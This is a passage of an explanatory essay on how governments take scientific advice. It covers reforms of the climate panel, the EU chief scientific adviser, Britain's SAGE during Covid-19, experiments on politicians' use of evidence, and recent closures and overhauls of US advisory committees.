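The review attributed the glacier error mostly to people not following the rules. The panel already required authors to examine unpublished or unreviewed sources critically. But the 2007 assessment had attracted about 90,000 review comments, which made serious objections hard to tell from minor ones. The reviewers wanted editors to pick out the most important objections and make sure that the authors answered them. They also found that one summary had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, including some too vague to disprove.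 They recommended that authors record how they had arrived at each confidence rating.

The panel adopted many of the council's recommendations in 2010 and 2011, including new guidance on uncertainty, clearer duties for review editors, a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. It was less willing to share control. The council had recommended an executive committee that included outsiders, but the panel created one made up of its own office-holders. The council also recommended that a chair serve for only one assessment, but Pachauri, who was already working on his second, stayed until 2015.

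### The European Commission's chief scientific adviser

The European Commission tried the simplest arrangement, a single adviser to its president. The biologist Anne Glover took up the new post in 2012. After she said publicly that genetically modified foods were no riskier than conventional ones, the president, José Manuel Barroso, issued what Pielke calls a soft rebuke. Barroso said that Glover's role was "purely advisory" and that her views did not necessarily represent the Commission's.

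In July 2014 Greenpeace and eight other campaign groups asked the incoming European Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to abolish the post of chief scientific adviser, then held by Anne Glover. They argued that the post gave one person too much influence, and that Glover's advice to the president remained secret although her statements to the press were public. Many scientists and scientific societies defended her, and some suspected that the campaigners' real objection was to her view of genetically modified crops. The complaint about secrecy was fair even if that was the motive.

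Juncker let the post lapse that November. The following year the Commission replaced it with a group of seven scientists, who publish their advice and can draw on evidence reviews by Europe's academies. The group's advice covers more subjects and is harder to dismiss as one person's opinion, but the group can't give the president a quick answer in person. Glover had little access to the president either, so the Commission probably gave up less than her defenders feared.

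### What openness repaired

Openness seems to have helped most with food. John Krebs, the first chairman of the Food Standards Agency, wrote at the end of his term that the agency had begun to build public confidence. Krebs (2005) cited a 2003 Norwegian study that found confidence in food safety was higher in Britain than in five other European Union countries. Krebs was judging his own agency and admitted that trust is notoriously difficult to measure. The BSE epidemic was also fading by then, which would have reassured people whether or not the agency's board met in public. Still, Britain ranked highest in that comparison only seven years after it was at the centre of Europe's worst food scandal.

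Habits inside the government changed more slowly. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist and the scientific member of the Phillips inquiry, warned that the "same old gang" seemed to be running the new environment and food department, and that the public might not believe what the government was doing (The Independent, *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'*).

Doubleday and Wilsdon describe the British advisory system of 2013 as largely a product of the BSE crisis. In their collection, Jack Stilgoe and Simon Burall distinguish open doors, which let new people contribute, from closed windows, which only let outsiders see in. Most of the reforms were windows. Outsiders could see what the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had recommended and that ministers had refused it, but this transparency did not settle who should decide or protect the adviser who kept pointing out the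 refusal. Britain's next serious test was the Covid-19 pandemic, when the main advisory group at first published neither its papers nor its members' names.

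## How Britain used scientific advice in the Covid-19 pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. More than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid.

### How SAGE worked

SAGE has no permanent members, because the government picks experts to suit each emergency. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) how SAGE worked.

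1. Patrick Vallance, the government chief scientific adviser, convened the first meeting on 22 January 2020. He chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and together they chose the first experts.
2. Officials sent in questions, at first mainly through the Cabinet Office team that served COBR, the government's emergency committee. In March, for example, the team asked for advice on a possible lockdown of London, according to *SAGE discussion on London lockdown* (2020).
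3. Sub-groups prepared the evidence. The modelling group, SPI-M-O, compared results from several universities and agreed a statement. SAGE discussed SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) the day after its date, 2 March. Another group, SPI-B, advised on how people were likely to behave.
4. SAGE debated the evidence while officials from government departments listened. Its secretariat then wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement, and the two chairs approved them.
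5. The secretariat sent the minutes around government, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

The consensus statement dates from a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended giving ministers a single, rounded account of the science. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by two days at most.

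Vallance and Whitty did not tell SAGE what ministers had said in private. This shielded the scientists from political pressure but also kept them from learning which advice had been useful. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said that working out which decisions their advice had affected was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork". Ministers couldn't question most of the scientists, which is one reason Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, set up a separate Scottish group.

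### What the advisers knew in March 2020

SAGE had to estimate how many people had the virus and how quickly that number was doubling. It corrected its estimate of the number of people infected about a week before it corrected its estimate of the doubling time.

- On 13 March SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days old and that there were more cases than it had thought. In the published *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it advised household isolation and distancing for the elderly and vulnerable "soon". A restricted version, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), has the firmer "as soon as practical".
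- On 16 March it estimated 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, doubling every five or six days, and left school closures for its next meeting (*Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*). Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact but did not compel them.
- On 18 March SAGE still considered a doubling time of five to seven days reasonable. The government announced that schools would close.
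- On 20 March the modelling group found that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), it thought London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. Johnson told pubs and restaurants to close.
- On 23 March SAGE put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days (*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020)). That evening Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

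An official briefing, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), used the five-day doubling time and predicted that London's intensive care beds would be full in 15 days. London had 800 beds, with just over 100 in use, so three doublings would fill them. With a three-day doubling time, that would take nine days. The modelling group thought new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, so on the faster estimate even an immediate lockdown would come too late to keep London within its normal capacity.

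Vallance later told the inquiry that SAGE had recognised over the weekend of 14 and 15 March that growth was faster. The climate scientist James Annan challenged this in a letter on the blog julesandjames (2023), pointing out that SAGE used the slower growth rate on 16 and 18 March. Annan is right about the rate, although the minutes of 13 March support Vallance's claim that the advisers knew there were more cases.

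The dates affect who deserves the blame for the delay. On 18 March SAGE thought school closures combined with other measures could make the epidemic shrink, so ministers who waited another five days were not clearly defying their advisers. A 2020 Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*, suggested that Johnson's failure might turn out to be that he didn't question the scientists' assumptions.

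Hallett's inquiry found fault with the advisers too. It concluded that containment had failed by 12 March, and criticised Whitty for not wanting Britain to be the first country to abandon it, as Pym reported in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. But much of the trouble came from old data. If cases double every three days and the data are six days old, there are four times as many cases as the data show. An AI model could have analysed the data faster, but they would still have been out of date.

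### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance later said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the inquiry that ministers had used it as a "shield" for unpopular decisions.

Johnson testified that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had shown him the limits of the phrase "following the science", because only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas. But the government kept using it. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase by saying that politicians had considered the advice and then decided. That may be accurate, but a listener would be unlikely to infer from the word "following" that politicians had made their own decisions.

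Ministers did not always follow the advice. In September 2020 SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider introducing immediately, but Johnson did not announce a second national lockdown until the end of October.

Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Whether the phrase contributed to the abuse is uncertain, because the advisers also stood beside ministers on television and might have attracted abuse anyway. Much of the criticism of the phrase also came from advisers, who had an interest in making clear that the decisions weren't theirs.

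### Missing questions and missing experts

John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said the modelling group had been slow to examine lockdown in detail because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers had not told the scientists what they would tolerate, so the scientists guessed, and this delayed the work without anyone forbidding it. An AI adviser could likewise leave radical measures unexamined if its users ask only about mild ones.

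At other times the questions were too detailed. Vallance said ministers and officials asked for more precision than the evidence allowed, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the modelling group. Whitty thought a central office should have sorted the requests from the start. Advisers could also choose subjects themselves. The modelling group did much of its research without a commission, and the Scottish group offered unrequested advice eight times.

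The largest gap was in economics. SAGE's mandate did not include the economic costs of infection or of lockdown, and the government created no equivalent group of economists. It relied mainly on the Treasury. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said there was no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with or without a lockdown. She blamed the many unknowns, including how people would behave, but the Treasury never consulted SPI-B, the group that studied behaviour.

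In September 2020 a briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called the proposed circuit-breaker lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy without analysing the economic effect of letting infections rise. The following month Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June but decided that the Treasury already had the expertise.

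In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, the statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue that official figures tended to exaggerate the risk from Covid and understate the risks of the response. But better economic advice would not necessarily have favoured fewer restrictions, since an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy.

### The charge of groupthink

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, a member of the modelling group, thought SAGE emphasised consensus too much. Its minutes left out minority views, and he feared that this gave ministers too few options. Leon Danon, another member, complained that modellers from two London institutions dominated the group. Vallance admitted that the organisers had put diversity at risk by choosing people they already knew.

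Whitty replied that SAGE aimed to give a central view of the science, not to invent agreement, and that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion to Johnson in person. The advisers also said that officials could hear the arguments at meetings. Inviting every possible group, Whitty said, would have left the scientists less time to challenge one another.

Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. That is a good argument against giving ministers several rival opinions, but not against adding a sentence to the minutes about an important disagreement. Describing the disagreement in a spoken briefing doesn't fully solve the problem, because it helps only the people who hear it.

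On 17 March, Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, told the journalist Robert Peston that the new baseline estimate of the epidemic's doubling time was 4.3 days, according to Peston's *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (2020). SAGE's estimate the next day was still five to seven days. A wider range would have shown ministers that they might have less time. The discrepancy doesn't prove groupthink, because out-of-date figures can also mislead people who think independently.

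Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance, but that future minutes should state how confident the scientists are and why they are uncertain. SAGE did this only occasionally, although the climate panel had been doing it for years. Hallett also wanted advisers to offer ministers a range of options, a role close to that of Pielke's honest broker.

### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

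At first the government did not publish SAGE's minutes or its members' names, despite the openness rules Britain had adopted after mad cow disease. SAGE normally waited until an emergency had ended before publishing, and the Cabinet Office controlled the decision. So outside scientists couldn't check the advice ministers said they were following.

The government released the first papers on 20 March 2020. On 4 May it released the names of members who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it released the minutes. After that it usually published papers and minutes within two weeks of a meeting. By the end of April 2021 it had published 684 in total, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Vallance, who had started the process that led to publication, agreed that the government should have published from the beginning. Whitty also favoured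 publishing the advice by default but worried that publishing names exposed scientists and their families to abuse.

In the spring of 2020 David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, convened Independent SAGE. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, said the main reason was the secrecy around SAGE. The group gave *shadow advice*, meaning organised public advice from experts outside the official body.

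The case for Independent SAGE was strongest in those early months. Its scientists explained their reasoning in public when the government would not, and they gave journalists and politicians an expert view besides the official one. Hallett calls it one of the most visible outside commentators. The group may also have hastened the publication of SAGE's minutes, although Vallance was already working on that.

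The case against Independent SAGE is that it chose its own members, had no official mandate and used a name that people could easily confuse with that of the government's group. It also campaigned for particular policies, including a "zero Covid" strategy of trying to eliminate the virus from the country. In Pielke's terms that was issue advocacy. There was nothing wrong with doing it openly, but the name suggested a more independent version of SAGE, which was supposed to advise on science and leave policy to ministers. Once SAGE began publishing its papers, Independent SAGE remained useful as a critic, but its original justification was much weaker.

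On 20 September 2020, Johnson also met privately with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and with scientists who disagreed with the official advice. Ministers could get other opinions when they wanted them, though the public had no way to judge advice given in private.

### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

In the autumn of 2020 the modellers drafted several "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which described how bad the epidemic could realistically become without countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify the second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians then attacked the modellers when the numbers did not come true. But the scenarios were not forecasts of what would actually happen, because they assumed there would be no countermeasures such as a lockdown.

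The modellers wrote simple guides for ministers and briefed journalists, but the confusion lasted throughout the pandemic. Vallance's private notes for 22 July 2020 record that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Hallett recommended a short course on modelling for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency.

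The inquiry then made a similar mistake. It said in its summary that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. In February 2026 the statistics regulator objected that this overstated the certainty of the model. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that, in the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier, so the figure includes the effect of both changes (Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*).

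The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive and said the error came from condensing an 800-page report (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). The full report had used "estimated" and "could have". Connah stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which also rested on other evidence. Officials now use AI models to condense long reports, and a model that drops words like "estimated" would mislead a minister in the same way.

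### The inquiry's recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett summed up the response of Britain's governments as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). But she found that SAGE had given high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. Keir Starmer, prime minister when the report came out in November 2025, highlighted its finding that the advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling (Starmer's *Written Statements* (2025)).

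The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the recommendations in March 2026. It had already arranged for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. It promised to refresh its register of experts and to update how it selects them during 2026, but it committed only to exploring open calls as a way to recruit them. It also said that by 2027 it would update the terms for SAGE's scientists and develop guidance on compensating their employers.

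The government was more cautious about openness. Hallett wanted governments to publish scientific, economic and social advice routinely during an emergency, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. The government said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but made no equally specific promise about economic advice. It also said the government of the day should weigh the risks of publishing against factors including "public opinion". That could let ministers withhold advice because it was unpopular, even though voters would then have most reason to want it.

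In her first report, in 2024, Hallett had recommended a larger change: an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies. She called this the report's most important proposal. Ministers sidestepped it in January 2025, according to Markson's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (2025).

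## What experiments show about party, evidence and trust in experts

Historical cases can't show what Nixon or Johnson would have done with better advice. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving evidence to randomly chosen politicians and comparing them with others who didn't receive it. They can also count the studies each party cites.

### Which science each party cites

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) is the largest count, covering 49,345 reports and hearing documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite one as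 those from right-leaning think tanks.

Committees handle different subjects, so following the same committee as control changes is more informative than comparing different committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its citations to science rose by an average of 196 in the following two-year Congress.

The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5–6% of the papers appeared in documents from both, about half of what Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Two think-tank documents on the minimum wage show how this can happen. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Each document could be accurate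 and still mislead someone who read only that one. An official who asks an AI model only about job losses could get a brief that misleads in the same way.

A committee can decide first and look for supporting studies afterwards, so a citation doesn't show that the study influenced the decision. Much of the congressional material also consists of witnesses' statements, so the count partly reflects whom the committees invited. Furnas and colleagues ran a preliminary check, which did not support the idea that Republicans were instead getting their evidence from people outside universities and research organisations. They also point out that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats more, which would leave Republicans with less to cite.

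Distrust is another possible cause. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, such as congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among them, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Respondents in both parties trusted scientists more than their party's voters did.

The parties do share some research. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that the overlap was concentrated in monetary policy and health care, and was rare on climate, inequality, race and gender. The shared papers tended to be older than those only one party used, and other scientists had cited them far more often. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*,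 Furnas gave the example of tax policy, where the parties want different things but cite some of the same economists.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome numbers

Politicians can also disagree about what a single table shows. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested 954 Danish local councillors, 39% of the country's total. Some of them saw these invented figures and had to choose the better-performing school.

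| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The private school did better, with 84% of its parents satisfied, compared with 77% at the public school. But the councillors had to work that out themselves, and it was easy to get wrong because the public school had a larger number of satisfied parents.

When the labels were "School A" and "School B", about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their views on private provision made no clear difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84–98% of the councillors whose views best fitted the right answer chose it, compared with 38–61% of those whose views clashed with it most. These ranges cover two versions of the test, one about schools and one about road maintenance. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, interpreting information in a way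 that protects what one already believes. Ordinary Danes showed it to a similar degree.

Baekgaard and colleagues gave the councillors one, three or five lines of figures on two providers of rehabilitation after surgery, all favouring the same one. When the private provider was better, the gap between the councillors who most favoured private provision and those who most opposed it grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help.

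Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the researchers, described the work in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, under a headline that politicians "double down" when they get more evidence. The headline is too strong. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the answer got better at finding it, while those who disliked it changed little, and the growth was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. Dahlmann and Petersen expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually.

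The figures were fictitious and the answers had no consequences, so some councillors may have given their general opinion of private schools. The extra lines also repeated one pattern instead of adding a different kind of evidence. Perhaps most importantly, nobody worked out the percentages for the councillors, as a competent adviser would. "84% against 77%" is much harder to misread than the table, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have helped. It might not have, since *Biased by Design*, a summary of later research, reports that politicians resist attempts to reduce such biases more than the public does.

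### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Two trials in Brazil had more encouraging results. In the first, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gave 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials could trade tickets for the result of a study on early-childhood programmes. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and they valued large studies more than small ones.

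Learning a result changed what officials expected such a programme to achieve in their own town, although about a quarter did not change their estimates. On average, officials were no more receptive to results that confirmed their expectations than to results that contradicted them.

The second trial measured what towns did. At a conference for newly elected mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

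That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The effect of an invitation was only about 4 points, because most invited mayors didn't attend. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible. The Brazilian evidence concerned reminder letters, which are cheap, bring in money and seem unlikely to divide parties, while the Danish evidence concerned private provision of public services, which Danish politicians argue about constantly. The Brazilian presenter also told mayors what the studies had found, while the Danish councillors had to interpret raw counts. Either difference could explain why evidence worked better in Brazil, and these studies can't show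 which one mattered more.

### What advocacy costs experts

Pielke warned that stealth advocacy would reduce public trust in scientists. The experiments have mostly tested open advocacy, so they provide only indirect evidence about his claim.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, an experiment one of the team described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Five of the six statements they tested did not harm the credibility of the scientist or of other climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. However, one post from a stranger is a mild test, and a scientist who campaigns for years might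 lose more credibility.

Scientists may also be able to disclose their values without losing trust. Hicks and Lobato repeated an earlier online experiment and found no evidence that disclosure reduced trust, although the scientist's conclusion did seem to affect it. This suggests that advisers worried about inductive risk can safely say how bad they think each kind of error would be.

Endorsing a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half read about the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design.

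Nature's endorsement of Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust rose by 0.11, so the gap between the two groups more than tripled. The share of Trump supporters who asked for a Nature article on how well vaccines worked against new variants fell from 37% to 23%. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

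Zhang also found that Trump supporters lost some trust in American scientists generally, but the effect was much smaller, at about 0.15 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that the loss of trust in *Nature* was robust, but that the evidence for a loss of trust in scientists generally was weaker.

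Newer experiments suggest that the wider harm is real. In *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 6,281 participants, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections. Endorsements reduced trust in science, mainly among moderates and conservatives. The loss among moderates means the harm isn't confined to people who already opposed the candidate.

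All these experiments showed the endorsement to people who might never have heard of it, and measured their reactions almost immediately. They show that an endorsement can do harm, but not how much harm Nature's did in 2020 or how long the harm lasted. The participants were also members of the public, and a minister who works with an adviser every week has much more evidence for deciding whether to trust that adviser.

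In reply to Zhang's findings, Nature's editors wrote that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out" (quoted by Stewart-Williams). The journal endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. A journal may reasonably decide to lose some readers over a principle, but that is a bad choice for an advisory body that has to serve whoever wins.

Even advocacy by an institution's members can limit what the institution does. In the 1980s, about 60% of the members of the National Academy of Sciences signed a petition against Reagan's missile shield. Frank Press, then the academy's president, said in a 2006 interview that this was why the academy never studied the plan. He thought politicians would have dismissed even a balanced committee's report. His account, which appears in Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* (2026), rests on his memory of events two decades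 earlier. Congress still had the Office of Technology Assessment's work on missile defense, but conservatives were attacking it as biased, and a second opinion would have been valuable.

### Is the problem supply or demand?

The Brazilian trials suggest that governments sometimes fail to use evidence because nobody has brought it to them. Officials were willing to give something up to get research, yet about two-thirds of towns were not using reminders, a cheap policy that the research supported. But bringing officials the evidence often wasn't enough. Of every 100 mayors who attended the session, roughly 32 would have used reminders anyway, 10 used them because they attended, and 58 still did not.

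The Danish councillors had all the figures they needed, and those who disliked the answer did little better when given five times as many. Persuading people to trust the source is also hard. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did. Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*, reports that brief interventions designed to close the gap did not work.

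The minimum-wage documents show a different problem. Research existed on both incomes and jobs, and both think tanks used research, but neither think tank had much reason to look at the effects the other side cared about.

Better evidence therefore seems most likely to change a decision when the policy is cheap and the parties aren't already fighting over it. AI systems can summarize research at very low cost, which should help most with decisions like the Brazilian one. On subjects that divide the parties, more summaries will probably do little. An AI adviser might be more useful there if it had to report the main effects each side cares about, whoever asked. None of these trials tested such a requirement, and a politician who disliked the extra findings could still leave them out of the final document.

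## Replacing the advisers: US committees and the fair-balance rule

Politicians who dislike the evidence can leave it out of a document or, if they appoint the advisers, replace them. In the United States, the main legal limit on replacing advisers is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers about 1,000 committees of outside experts. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has closed many of these committees and changed the membership of others.

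### What the 1972 law requires

Congress passed the Act because advisory committees had multiplied and worked with little consistency or openness. The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, quotes the Supreme Court's view that the Act was meant to make committees accountable to the public and to reduce wasteful spending on them. Its main rules are these:

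- *Charter.* Before a committee meets, the agency must file a document stating the committee's purpose. Agencies normally renew charters every two years.
- *Open meetings.* The agency must announce meetings in advance and let the public attend, with exceptions such as the confidential review of grant applications.
- *Public records.* Anyone can read a committee's minutes, reports and working papers, unless another law protects them.
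- *Fair balance.* The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and in the functions the committee has to perform.
- *Independence.* Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice.

The Act has several gaps. An agency can usually close a committee that Congress did not create. Congress created more than 580 committees, and agencies can't close many of those on their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. But an agency can stop a committee's work without closing it, by not calling meetings or by leaving it with no members. The Department of Homeland Security removed every member of about a dozen boards.

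The Act also covers only bodies that advise. In 2025 the Supreme Court said that a task force on preventive healthcare had stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, therefore asked whether the Act still covered the government's vaccine committee. Both sides agreed that it did, but under the Supreme Court's reasoning a committee can lose the protection of fair balance when its recommendations become binding and so matter most.

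Balance is also hard to define. A federal appeals court has said that an agency can balance a committee in many ways, and the Act gives no formula for deciding which are fair. It does not specify, for example, whether a vaccine committee needs a member who doubts vaccines.

### How many committees have closed

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to disband "unnecessary" advisory committees. Two news organisations later counted the closures, and their totals look inconsistent at first.

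Bloomberg Law counted about 160 terminated committees across the whole government in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, roughly 15% of the total. Nature's analysis, in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found more than 100 at science agencies.

| Agency | Committees closed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | 77 | Two in fiscal 2024 |
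| National Science Foundation | 14 | It had 52 |
| NASA | 6 | It had 11 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | One new committee replaced them |

These figures add up to 103. The health department's 77 are 48% of Bloomberg's 160, which matches Bloomberg's statement that the department accounted for nearly half. The two counts are therefore consistent, and most of the difference between them comes from committees on other subjects, such as fruit and vegetable farming.

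Since 1997, agencies had closed an average of 39 committees a year and opened an average of 47. The Trump administration had opened only six by the end of October 2025.

The totals measure lost advice imperfectly. More than two dozen of the closed committees reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, which gave much of that work to temporary panels. The Act does not cover those panels, so they need not be balanced. But the totals leave out committees that still exist and no longer meet. The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years.

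The White House said the committees were redundant, cost taxpayers money and had done little to inform policy during the Covid-19 pandemic. A health department spokeswoman added that the committees had "allowed the United States to remain the sickest developed nation". Trump had already told agencies in 2019, during his first term, to close about a third of the committees that the law did not require. Officials complained then that unaccountable committees were slowing regulation.

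Some closures were reasonable. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, told Nature that some panels become obsolete. But agencies had recommended keeping almost a third of the committees that closed. The Transportation Department, for instance, wanted to keep one on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft. The savings were also small. The fruit and vegetable committee had cost $81,000 in its last full year, mostly for travel, and one member said the committee was willing to meet online.

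In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which advises and oversees the National Science Foundation. A White House spokesperson said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had raised constitutional questions about the board because the Senate does not confirm its members. Dismissing the members doesn't resolve those questions, which would also apply to their successors until Congress changed the law. The White House said it wanted Congress to do so.

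Brian Feinstein, who studies expert panels at the University of Pennsylvania, found the closures puzzling for a different reason. Earlier conservative presidents had instead filled committees with experts who shared their views, as a counterweight to career officials. The administration took that approach with the vaccine committee.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the government on vaccines since 1964. Its members vote in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt each recommendation. Federal laws then require private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover the vaccines that the committee recommends. The government also buys vaccines for poorer children from a list that the committee sets.

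On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. Kennedy said that conflicts of interest plagued the committee and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry. Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* quotes Kennedy as putting public trust "above any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda". He announced the first replacements on 11 June.

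The concern about conflicts of interest had some basis, because vaccine experts have often worked with the companies that make vaccines. But a conflict is a reason to remove the member who has it, and Kennedy removed every member. The committee's selection process already required applicants to submit conflict-of-interest and ethics forms.

Kennedy later removed medical societies' representatives from the committee's working groups, calling the societies "special interest groups". The Act warns against the influence of special interests, but also against that of the official who appoints the members. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* describes Kennedy as a long-time anti-vaccine activist who had made millions of dollars working with lawyers suing a vaccine manufacturer.

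The government changed its vaccine recommendations several times between May 2025 and January 2026, and only some of the changes went through the committee.

| Date | Change | Did the committee vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CDC stopped recommending Covid vaccines in pregnancy and left them to individual decision for healthy children | No (the old members were still in place) |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative | Yes |
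| September 2025 | Covid vaccines became an individual decision for adults and children | Yes |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination at birth became an individual decision if the mother tests negative | Yes, by 8 to 3 |
| January 2026 | The number of vaccines routinely recommended for children fell from 17 to 11 | No |

Kevin Ault, a former committee member, told CIDRAP that the new committee had concentrated on one study of the hepatitis B vaccine at birth when dozens were available. After Trump asked for a vaccine schedule closer to those of other rich countries, the CDC made the largest change in January without going through even Kennedy's own appointees. It relied instead on other health officials and on comparisons with countries such as Denmark.

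### What "fairly balanced" meant in court

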